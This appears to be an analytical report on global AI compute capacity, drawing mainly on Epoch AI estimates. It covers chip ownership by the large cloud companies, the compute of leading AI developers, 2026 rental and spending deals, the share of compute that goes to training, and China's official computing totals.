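| Alphabet (Google) | 5.0 million H100e | 4.3–5.9 million | 25% | TPU |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | – | 17% | Nvidia |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | – | 12% | Trainium, Nvidia |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 1.9–2.8 million | 12% | Nvidia, AMD |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | – | 5% | Nvidia |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 0.81–0.87 million | 4% | Nvidia |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 million | – | 3% | Nvidia |

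Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. That leaves about 3 million H100e for everyone else, including the smaller neoclouds and companies such as Tesla, which said it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.

Google's lead looks secure, since even the low end of its interval is well above the central estimate for Microsoft. But the lead depends on the count of Google's TPUs, which provide about 3.7 million of its 5 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. With only its Nvidia chips, about 1.2 million H100e, Google would rank behind Meta.

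Epoch AI's estimates for companies that buy mainly from Nvidia share part of their error. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, its figures for Microsoft and Meta are both too high, but their ranking stays the same. As Epoch AI points out, overlapping intervals therefore do not necessarily mean that either company could be ahead.

Ownership may also become harder to assign. In April 2026 Epoch AI expected Anthropic to buy many TPUs directly, after Broadcom reported $21 billion of orders from the company. One gigawatt of TPUv7s would be about 600,000 chips, equivalent to 1.4 million H100s. But *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. That would buy only about 40,000 chips, even at the $12,000 each that Epoch AI thinks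 Google pays. The filing also lists $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by the end of June, so other companies may own most of the hardware that Anthropic has ordered.

### CoreWeave's fleet

CoreWeave is the best-documented large owner because it has published both chip counts and power figures.

| End of year | GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW |
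| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW |
| 2025 | Not disclosed | 850 MW |

The GPUs that CoreWeave added in 2024 work out at 1,472 watts each. Nearly all of them must have been H100s or H200s, because CoreWeave did not install Blackwells until early 2025. According to server specifications, an H100's share of its server needs 1,275 watts, and adding 14% for network switches and other shared equipment brings this to 1,454. The close match is good evidence that CoreWeave reports IT power. If it reported facility power, the figure per GPU would be at least 1,700 watts at the peak PUE that Epoch AI normally assumes.

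The number of chips CoreWeave added in 2025 has to be estimated from the 490 MW of capacity it added that year. That would have been enough for 333,000 H100s or, at 2,080 watts each, 236,000 B200s, which would have had the computing power of almost 600,000 H100s. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix as Nvidia's other customers outside China, after a short lag. This gives about 247,000 new GPUs, mostly Blackwells, with a total computing power of 508,000 to 556,000 H100e. Including older chips, CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs running at the end of 2025, or 781,000 H100e (90% interval 758,000 to 805,000).

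That interval seems too narrow. It allows for errors in the figures for Nvidia's sales, the lag and the power each chip needs, but not for the possibility that CoreWeave bought a different mix of chips than other customers did.

Epoch AI checked the result against CoreWeave's revenue. It assumed that H100s rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, and that customers pay for 80% of the available hours. The estimated fleet would then have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, 3% less than the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. The close match supports the estimate of how much capacity the company had, but is weak evidence about the chip mix. At those prices, 333,000 H100s would earn $666,000 an hour and 236,000 B200s would earn $708,000, a difference of 6%, even though the B200s have nearly 80% more computing power in total.

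Another of Epoch AI's checks comes close to its main estimate only by coincidence. It multiplies CoreWeave's 850 MW by Abilene's ratio of 864 H100e per megawatt to get 734,000 H100e, but that ratio treats Abilene's facility power as IT power. The correct ratio would give about 1.05 million H100e, which is too high for CoreWeave because over 40% of its capacity dates from before Blackwell.

### OpenAI

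OpenAI is the only leading AI developer to have published its total power capacity over several years. To convert the 1.9 GW that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025 into computing power, Epoch AI has to work out which chips the company was renting. It assumes that OpenAI's providers used mainly Nvidia chips and kept the older ones running. On these assumptions, each year's new capacity has roughly the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales about a quarter earlier.

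Suppose OpenAI added 100 MW in a year when Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip. The 1,500-watt chip would account for 60% of the power of the chips sold, so Epoch AI would assign 60 MW to it and 40 MW to the other, then convert each amount into H100e.

The result is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval allows for rounding and for a 10% chance that OpenAI was reporting facility power. A rounding error of 50 MW would be a quarter of the 0.2 GW that OpenAI reported for 2023, but less than 3% of the figure for 2025.

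OpenAI's electrical power roughly tripled in each of the two years. Its computing power grew faster, roughly quadrupling each year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Over the two years it grew about 17-fold, from 103,000 H100e.

OpenAI's capacity can also be estimated from its spending on cloud computing, which was reportedly $16.3 billion in 2025. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, within the range of contract prices SemiAnalysis reported that August, this would rent about 1.24 million H100e for a full year. OpenAI's capacity was growing quickly, so it must have had more than that by December. Epoch AI's fuller calculation uses OpenAI's estimated rate of spending at the end of the year and gives 1.64 million H100e (90% interval 1.14 to 2.41 million).

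The two methods use different evidence, so their agreement for 2025 is encouraging. They differ more for 2024, when the spending estimate is 506,000 H100e and the power estimate is 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because converting a year's spending into capacity on one date takes more assumptions.

OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 give some further support for the $16.3 billion spending figure. They show total costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. This is only a rough check, because the payments to Microsoft may cover more than computing and OpenAI also rented from other companies.

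None of these estimates includes the chips that Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Counting them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. OpenAI did not pay for those chips or control them, so leaving them out makes sense when estimating how much computing it could use for its own work.

### The conflict over Anthropic

The main figure for Anthropic's capacity comes from a competitor, OpenAI, which estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters as much as OpenAI. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, only 42% as much as OpenAI.

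OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity is much higher than Anthropic's spending suggests. Bias probably does not explain the difference, because OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic's capacity look small. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes how OpenAI presented its lead as a selling point.

Epoch AI suggests several other explanations. One is that Anthropic's chips may do less work per watt, because more than half of its power probably went to Trainium2. Epoch AI estimates that a megawatt of Trainium2s provides about 754 H100e, compared with 977 for a mix of Nvidia chips and TPUs. Accounting for this difference reduces Anthropic's estimated total to 1.19 million H100e (90% interval 0.84 to 1.72 million), or 68% of OpenAI's.

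Anthropic's capacity also grew faster than OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had only 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, and a company that gets most of its chips late in the year pays for only a few months of their use that year. If both companies had grown at a steady percentage rate through 2025, Anthropic's average computing power over the year would have been about 63% of OpenAI's.

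Different prices could explain the rest. On those assumptions, Anthropic would have paid about $1.40 per H100e-hour and OpenAI about $2.10. A discount of a third is plausible for a company that relies on Trainium and TPUs, which cost cloud providers less than Nvidia's chips do. If most of Anthropic's growth came in the last months of the year, the discount could have been smaller. The two companies may also define cloud spending differently.

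Data-centre evidence supports a total of about a million H100e for Anthropic. New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. The Mississippi site had another 200,000, though Anthropic may not have been its only user. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. These figures make it hard to believe that Anthropic had only about 730,000 H100e, or 42% of OpenAI's capacity.

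Comparisons between Anthropic and OpenAI are also flawed because the estimate for Anthropic includes the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to its models, but the estimate for OpenAI leaves out the equivalent chips at Microsoft. Anthropic's are included because it pays for the computing when Amazon, Google or Microsoft makes these sales. Epoch AI thinks this accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025.

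### Laboratories inside larger companies

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's main AI division, mostly use chips that their parent companies own. To estimate each lab's share, Epoch AI has to take the parent company's total and subtract the chips that are not yet running and those that serve other parts of the business or outside customers.

Of Google's 5 million H100e, about 3.4 million were probably running at the end of 2025. Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI computing goes to its cloud business. The cloud half includes some of DeepMind's work, because businesses reach its Gemini models through Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which also runs services such as advertising and search. DeepMind's total is then:

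3.42 million × (0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57%) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The 90% interval is 1.0 to 2.5 million, so DeepMind may have had more computing power than OpenAI, or much less. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind uses about 40% of Google's computing power for training alone. That would suggest a higher total, but it is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because it would leave only 10% for all of Google's other internal uses, including Gemini's consumer products.

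Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running. It used much of this capacity to choose which posts and advertisements people saw, and the models that do this are now so large that training them takes thousands of GPUs. Meta said early in 2025 that most of its capex that year would support its core business, but that business also needs equipment other than AI chips. Analysts estimated, in passing on a podcast, that Meta uses 50–60% of its GPUs for recommendations. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's AI division used about half of the company's chips, with a range of 33% to 80%, plus a small amount of rented capacity.

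SpaceXAI's figure is the most certain because SpaceX has published chip counts for much of its capacity. The two Colossus sites had about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI probably rented another 30,000 to 120,000. Epoch AI puts SpaceXAI's total at 635,000, while its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave 615,000.

| Developer | Computing power in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
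|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at its share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at its share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | SpaceX's chip counts |

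"In use" means that a developer had the chips available. Some may have been idle at times.

### The developers' share of the world total

The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. This is 38% of the 16 million running worldwide if the deployment lag was one quarter, or about half of the 12 million running if it was two. But a longer lag would also mean fewer working chips at Google and Meta. At the low end of Epoch AI's range for the fraction of those companies' chips in operation, the five developers' share with a two-quarter lag falls to about 47%.

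More than half of the world's AI computing power was therefore probably used for something else. Epoch AI has no full breakdown, but the likely uses include recommendation systems, image generation, biology, robotics, freely downloadable models and the work of smaller AI developers. OpenAI had 11–15% of the operating total.

Adding users' totals to owners' totals counts the same chips twice. The seven owners in the earlier table had about 15.7 million H100e, and adding the five developers' 6.1 million would bring the total to nearly 22 million. That is more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, even though the list leaves out Chinese companies and most neoclouds.

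Some chips could be counted three times. Microsoft almost certainly provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, so a single GPU could count towards CoreWeave's chips, Microsoft's cloud capacity and a developer's computing power. A world total should include only the owners' figures. The users' figures can be added together if rented chips count only towards the tenant.

### Rentals and spending in 2026

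That condition has become harder to meet in 2026, because AI developers and their parent companies now rent computing capacity from one another. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the cost of Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other.

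Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. Epoch AI thinks these are Blackwells, which would make them equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. Meta's 2025 deals to rent capacity from CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius will cost $7–8 billion a year once all the capacity is available, if the reported Oracle deal lasts six years.

SpaceXAI therefore has far less computing power than its parent owns. The two Colossus sites now have about 1.75 million H100e. Subtracting Colossus 1 and Google's GPUs leaves about 1.2 million. SpaceXAI must have less than that, because Anthropic and Reflection AI, a smaller developer, also rent capacity from SpaceX.

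Anthropic's share of the industry's spending has grown quickly. The company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI puts its spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. If Anthropic spends at least as much in the last quarter, it will have spent at least about 58% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend that year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

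Computing power has probably grown more slowly than these bills. Anthropic says that computing under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year ones (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Short-term contracts made up about half of its third-quarter bill. If they cost twice as much for the same chips, they provided a third of the computing power it bought.

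Google's deal with SpaceX works out at about $11.50 per GPU-hour, compared with the $3.30 that SemiAnalysis reported for a GB200 on a long contract in August 2025. The deal may include other services, or Google may be paying a large premium to get chips quickly. In either case, converting 2026 spending into chips at 2025 prices could greatly overstate how many chips developers have.

Anthropic wants to replace its short-term contracts with cheaper capacity. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has committed about $895 billion, mostly to computing and infrastructure. Much of this is for Anthropic Direct, the company's own dedicated infrastructure. Cape Fear Advisors notes that $213.8 billion of the commitments either depend on another company's financing, buildings or approvals, or include a right to cancel.

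In May 2026 Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep gaining on the rest of the industry, citing outside forecasts that each would have 5–6 GW by the end of the year. If the two companies started with 20% of the world's computing power and quadrupled their own each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years. If the world's grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has since measured, their share would double in about 19 months. Their share could not keep growing this fast for long in either case, because the two companies would soon need most of the chips that the industry can make.

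## How much of the capacity goes to training?

The five leading developors had about 6.1 million H100e available at the end of 2025, but they used some of that capacity to serve customers. How much went to training depends on whether "training compute" means all the chips a developer could train on, all the R&D compute it uses in a year, or only the operations in the final run, which produces a released model.

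These quantities differ greatly in size. Suppose a developer has 1 million H100e for a year, uses half of them for R&D and trains one new model on 100,000 of them for 90 days.

| Meaning of "training compute" | Equivalent number of H100e running all year | Share of the developer's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Chips available | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| R&D compute | 500,000 | 50% |
| Final run | About 25,000 | 2.5% |

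The developer has 40 times as much computing power as its final training run uses. The rest of its R&D compute goes to experiments, data generation and models it never releases. According to Epoch AI, 1 million H100 equivalents would be enough for dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

### From chips to operations

Analysts usually measure a final run by the number of calculations it takes:

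operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and engineers have to restart the run when something fails. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 H100e running for 90 days perform:

100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations

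For scale, the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which this cluster would pass in about two days. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Operations |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 15% utilisation | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 35% utilisation | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 30 days | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 165 days | 8.5 × 10²⁶ |
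| 16-bit arithmetic and 15% utilisation | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 35% utilisation and 165 days | 9.9 × 10²⁶ |

The last two rows differ more than eightfold, although the number of chips is the same.

The utilisation figures of 15% and 35% come from Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which uses them as the range for most kinds of training. It assumes lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing the answers is a form of inference, which uses the chips less efficiently. The range for reinforcement learning is 5–20% in the article's main text but 1–10% in its appendix. At 5%, the example cluster would need 540 days instead of 90 to perform the same number of operations.

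Developers still train many models in 16-bit arithmetic, which halves an H100's peak speed compared with 8-bit. Of the MiniMax and Z.ai models that Epoch AI examined, only MiniMax-M2 used 8-bit training. Two models with the same operation count may therefore have needed very different amounts of chip time.

### How developers divide their spending

The most detailed breakdown for a leading developer comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. Epoch AI gives the 2024 figures as $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years, so the $1 billion was only part of it. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. Because it is not clear how OpenAI separated research from training, Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of R&D compute, nearly three-quarters of the total.

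Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent roughly $480 million, or 9.6% of its R&D compute spending, on the final training runs of models it released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. Most of this was for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5's run used 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days at $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. The geometric mean of each range gives a cost of just under $400 million.

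The documents included a forecast for the last quarter of 2024, so actual spending may have differed. If the research figure was really $1 billion, the final runs' share rises to 12%.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI), disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI compared that spending with the estimated cost of training the models they released, allowing a quarter between spending and release.

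| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Final runs | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | About $480 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | About $27 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024–Sept 2025 | $141 million | About $32 million | 22.6% |

Final runs took less than a quarter of R&D spending at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others. MiniMax's share is the least certain because it depends heavily on the training cost of a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models reduces MiniMax's share to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%), but this is probably too low because it removes their final runs while leaving their experiments in the R&D total.

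The costs of the final runs are also rough estimates. For most models, Epoch AI started from an estimate of the operations, converted it to chip-hours and multiplied by an assumed rental price. With its ranges for utilisation and price, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic could cost between $12 million and $56 million to train. The R&D totals, by contrast, reflect what the companies actually paid, so if MiniMax and Z.ai rented chips for less than Epoch AI assumed, their final runs' share was smaller than the table shows.

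Shares of spending can also differ from shares of operations. Experiments tend to have lower utilisation than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. If final runs accounted for 10% of spending and had twice the utilisation of everything else, they would account for about 18% of operations.

Epoch AI's definition of a final run also excludes some very large training runs. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s and never released it. Under the definition, a run like that counts as other R&D.

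Epoch AI considered whether companies that trail the leaders need fewer experiments, since they can learn from published papers or train on a better model's answers. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to train its own. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this explanation, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to confirm it or rule it out.

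### What newer accounts add

OpenAI's spending shifted towards inference in 2025. It spent about $8 billion, half of its computing bill, on R&D that year, equivalent to about 900,000 H100e according to Epoch AI. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, the 90-day run in the example would cost about $320 million, or 4% of that $8 billion.

R&D compute is also much less than a company's total R&D expense. OpenAI's R&D expenses were $19 billion in 2025, and more than half of that went on staff, data and other costs. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that the company spent $34 billion in total, against revenue of $13 billion. R&D compute was therefore a little under a quarter of its total spending.

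For Google DeepMind, the closest equivalent is an item in Alphabet's accounts called "Alphabet-level activities", which is mostly shared AI research. The item grew from $10.5 billion in 2024 to $16.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks AI research accounted for perhaps $15–20 billion a year by the end of 2025. If half of that went to computing at a little under $1 per H100e-hour, DeepMind would have had around 1 million H100e for R&D. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence because Alphabet does not say how much of the item is spent on computing.

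Anthropic's 2026 share-listing documents have so far revealed more about its total spending on computing than about how that spending is divided. EconoTimes reports that the company spent $2.3 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, nearly twice its revenue of $1.2 billion. Unless Anthropic was serving its customers at a loss or had very many free users, at least about half of that must have gone to R&D. This is consistent with Epoch AI's statement that most of Anthropic's 2025 computing budget went to research and training.

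The same reasoning no longer works for 2026, because revenue has grown much faster than the computing bill. In the second quarter, Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Serving customers would have taken up about two-fifths of the computing bill if it cost 20% of revenue, and more than four-fifths if it cost 40%. Both are possible, so R&D's share of the bill could have been anywhere from less than a fifth to about three-fifths.

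The five leading developers had 38–50% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. If they all divided their computing as OpenAI did that year, their R&D used very roughly 19–25% of the world's operating capacity. Final training runs, at 10–23% of R&D, would then have used about 2–6% of the world's capacity.

Those percentages exclude training by Chinese companies, smaller developers and the parts of Meta and Google that recommend posts and choose advertisements.

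### Working back from a model

When a developer publishes enough about a model, analysts can estimate its training compute without knowing anything about the company's chips. For most language models, a good approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). Training therefore took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta reported that it used 30.84 million H100-hours. At the H100's 16-bit peak speed, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, so their utilisation was about 35%. That is at the top of Epoch AI's range, which suggests the range is reasonable for less well-run projects but a little low for the best ones.

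Few leading developers still publish the size of their models or the amount of training data. OpenAI gave both for GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld them for GPT-4 three years later. Analysts therefore have to use indirect evidence, and their estimates of training compute have very wide ranges. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 1–5 × 10²⁵ operations, but its range for the video model Sora Turbo runs from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶, a factor of 100.

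Training compute is even harder to estimate for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because developers add a large amount of reinforcement learning to an existing model. The formula does not cover the answers that the model generates during this stage. Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% as many operations as training the original model.

There was better evidence about the cluster used to train GPT-4.5 than about the model, so Epoch AI estimated the training compute from the cluster's size and the length of the run. With 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, the ends of its ranges for these two inputs imply between 0.9 × 10²⁶ and 4.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

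The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI released that model in July 2025, and far more capable models have come out since. At least one of them probably took more computing to train, so Grok 4 likely remains at the top of the list because developers haven't disclosed the size of larger runs.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6). If that trend has continued since Grok 4, the largest training run would now use around 5 × 10²⁷ operations. Individual models can depart from the trend. OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more training compute with each full generation, but Epoch AI believes GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5.

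### What a chip count can rule out

An estimate of a developer's fleet sets an upper limit on the size of its training runs. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, and a training run of 10²⁹ 8-bit operations would have required all of them to work for a year at 92% of peak speed. No developer achieves close to that utilisation, so a claim that OpenAI had done such a run on those chips would be false. The limit is a little less firm for newer chips, because Blackwells can do 4-bit arithmetic faster than 8-bit. A company that managed to train in 4-bit could therefore exceed a limit based on H100e.

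A chip count limits how large a training run can be, but it is very weak evidence of how large actual runs are. At 30% utilisation, Colossus 2's current 1.475 million H100e could perform 5 × 10²⁷ 8-bit operations in about 66 days. A single site could therefore complete a run as large as the trend predicts, but this is not evidence that anyone has done so.

Training runs can be far smaller than the available hardware allows. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train its leading models, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Behemoth, used less than a third as many. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025, but the main model it released that year apparently took less computing power to train than the one before.

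### Several sites, changing uses

The size of the largest possible training run also depends on whether chips in different places can work on it together. Long distances slow the constant exchange of results between chips that train a model together. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, but its largest site, New Carlisle, had about 470,000. If Anthropic could train at only one site, its largest possible run could use about 40% of its total capacity.

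A model can be trained across separate data centres despite the distance between them. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models on TPUs in several data centres, and OpenAI said it had trained GPT-4.5 in several at once. This makes Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5 less certain, because it relies on evidence about one Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. The true figure could be higher if many chips elsewhere took part. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because distant chips can generate answers separately and send back only the results.

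Mixing different kinds of chip in one run is harder, since each kind needs its own software. Anthropic has built a system that assigns jobs to its Trainiums, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs across several cloud companies, and Forlini reports that it took "years of significant investment". The system makes better use of these chips, but running separate jobs on them does not combine them into one large training cluster.

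Developers can also move chips between training and inference, for example by running experiments when fewer customers are online. But Epoch AI points out that a developer may be unable to reassign the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to its models.

An annual split between R&D and inference is only an average. OpenAI's even split in 2025 could mean that half of its chips did R&D all year, or that a much larger share did so for a few months before a major release and a smaller share afterwards. If OpenAI had used half of its end-of-year fleet for a single 90-day training run at 30% utilisation, the run would have performed about 4 × 10²⁷ 8-bit operations, eight times the estimate for Grok 4.

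## How much computing capacity does China have?

China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier, according to Ministry of Industry and Information Technology figures reported by Zhou and Zhao (2026) in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*. One exaflops is a billion billion operations per second. The ministry calls this capacity "intelligent computing power".

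The ministry's recent totals refer to 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second. Dividing the total by this speed gives:

2,592 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.6 million H100e

This is less than twice the current figure for Colossus 2. The conversion is approximate because some chips, unlike the H100, are not twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit.

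### What the official totals measure

The totals in the table come from Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), Digital China Summit (2025), CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025年)* (2025), China Daily (2026), World Internet Conference (2026), National Bureau of Statistics (2026) and Zhou and Zhao. CAICT is a think tank under the ministry.

| Date | Official total | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 90 exaflops | Different basis |
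| March 2025 | 748 exaflops | 0.76 million |
| June 2025 | 788 exaflops | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 exaflops | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 exaflops | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 exaflops | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 exaflops | 2.62 million |

The jump in China's reported capacity in the first three months of 2025 probably reflects a change of number format, because China cannot have installed seven times its existing capacity in that time. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) converted AI computing to 32-bit arithmetic, in which AI chips are far slower. Gu (2025) reported that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's AI computing at 725 exaflops in 2024, which fits the newer series. Comparing the 90 exaflops with the latest total gives 29-fold growth in under two years, but most of that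 growth is spurious.

China's capacity apparently rose by 540 exaflops in the last quarter of 2025, about twice the rise in the quarter before or the quarter after. This estimate uses a September 2025 total of about 1,050 exaflops, which is implied by the growth rate for September 2026. Many sites may have opened at the end of the year, or more sites may have started reporting.

The ministry does not explain in its announcements how it calculates its total. China News Service (2026) gives the March 2026 figure beside a count of 14.45 million racks in operating computing centres, which suggests that the ministry means installed equipment. But in its 2022 method, CAICT multiplied the number of AI servers shipped in each of the previous six years by their average speed. A total calculated that way would include servers that were in storage or switched off. *Nation's smart computing scale surges*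 (China Daily, 2026) reports that the ministry has since announced nationwide monitoring of computing power, which could make later totals more reliable.

The ministry aims to reach 9,800 exaflops by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). That is about 9.9 million H100e, or half of what the world had bought by the end of 2025. China could reach the target by growing its capacity about 37% a year, much slower than its recent pace.

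### The claim of 6,000 times

At a press conference on 21 April 2026, the ministry announced the March total of 1,882 exaflops. A South China Morning Post article that month, which also appeared in The Star as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), compared this total with the Chinese machines in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The 6,000-fold ratio implies that those machines had a combined speed of only about 0.3 exaflops.

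The Top500 uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is much more demanding than the 16-bit arithmetic in the ministry's figure. According to the article, the two are not directly comparable, and China's total would fall to an estimated 120–230 exaflops on the Top500's standard. That reduces the ratio to between about 400 and 750. Much of the remaining gap exists because the Top500 ranks only individual supercomputers whose owners choose to submit results. Chinese institutions had stopped submitting their most advanced machines, and AI companies in any country seldom submit their data centres.

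The same comparison would make almost any large AI site look secret. Colossus 2 has about 1,460 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly 800 times the Top500 speed of El Capitan, the fastest American supercomputer.

Two months later, a Chinese supercomputer called LineShine entered the Top500 in first place with 2.2 exaflops, according to TOP500 (2026). With the June total, the ratio fell sharply to less than 900. LineShine contains only ordinary processors and no AI chips. Experts quoted in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought the result might reveal more about China's wish for self-sufficiency than about its position in AI.

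The "current estimates" in the headline were therefore not estimates of AI computing. Analysts who estimate AI computing get totals close to the ministry's.

### Chips that China bought legally

The most complete of these estimates is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up the chips from each source. It starts with legal imports:

| Chip | Period of sale | Number | H100e |
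|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020–2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 2022–2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 2022–2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024–April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD chips | 2020–2025 | 36,000 | 22,000 |

China has computing capacity equivalent to about 460,000 Nvidia H100 chips (H100e), with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. About 380,000 H100e of this comes from the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with successive American export rules. The A800 and H800 were nearly as good as the chips they replaced, but had slower links between chips. The H20 is much slower at arithmetic, but it has fast memory, so its H100e figure understates how well it performs at inference.

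This is the best-documented part of the total because it draws on Epoch AI's analysis of the sellers' accounts. The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and analysts have to guess what share went to China.

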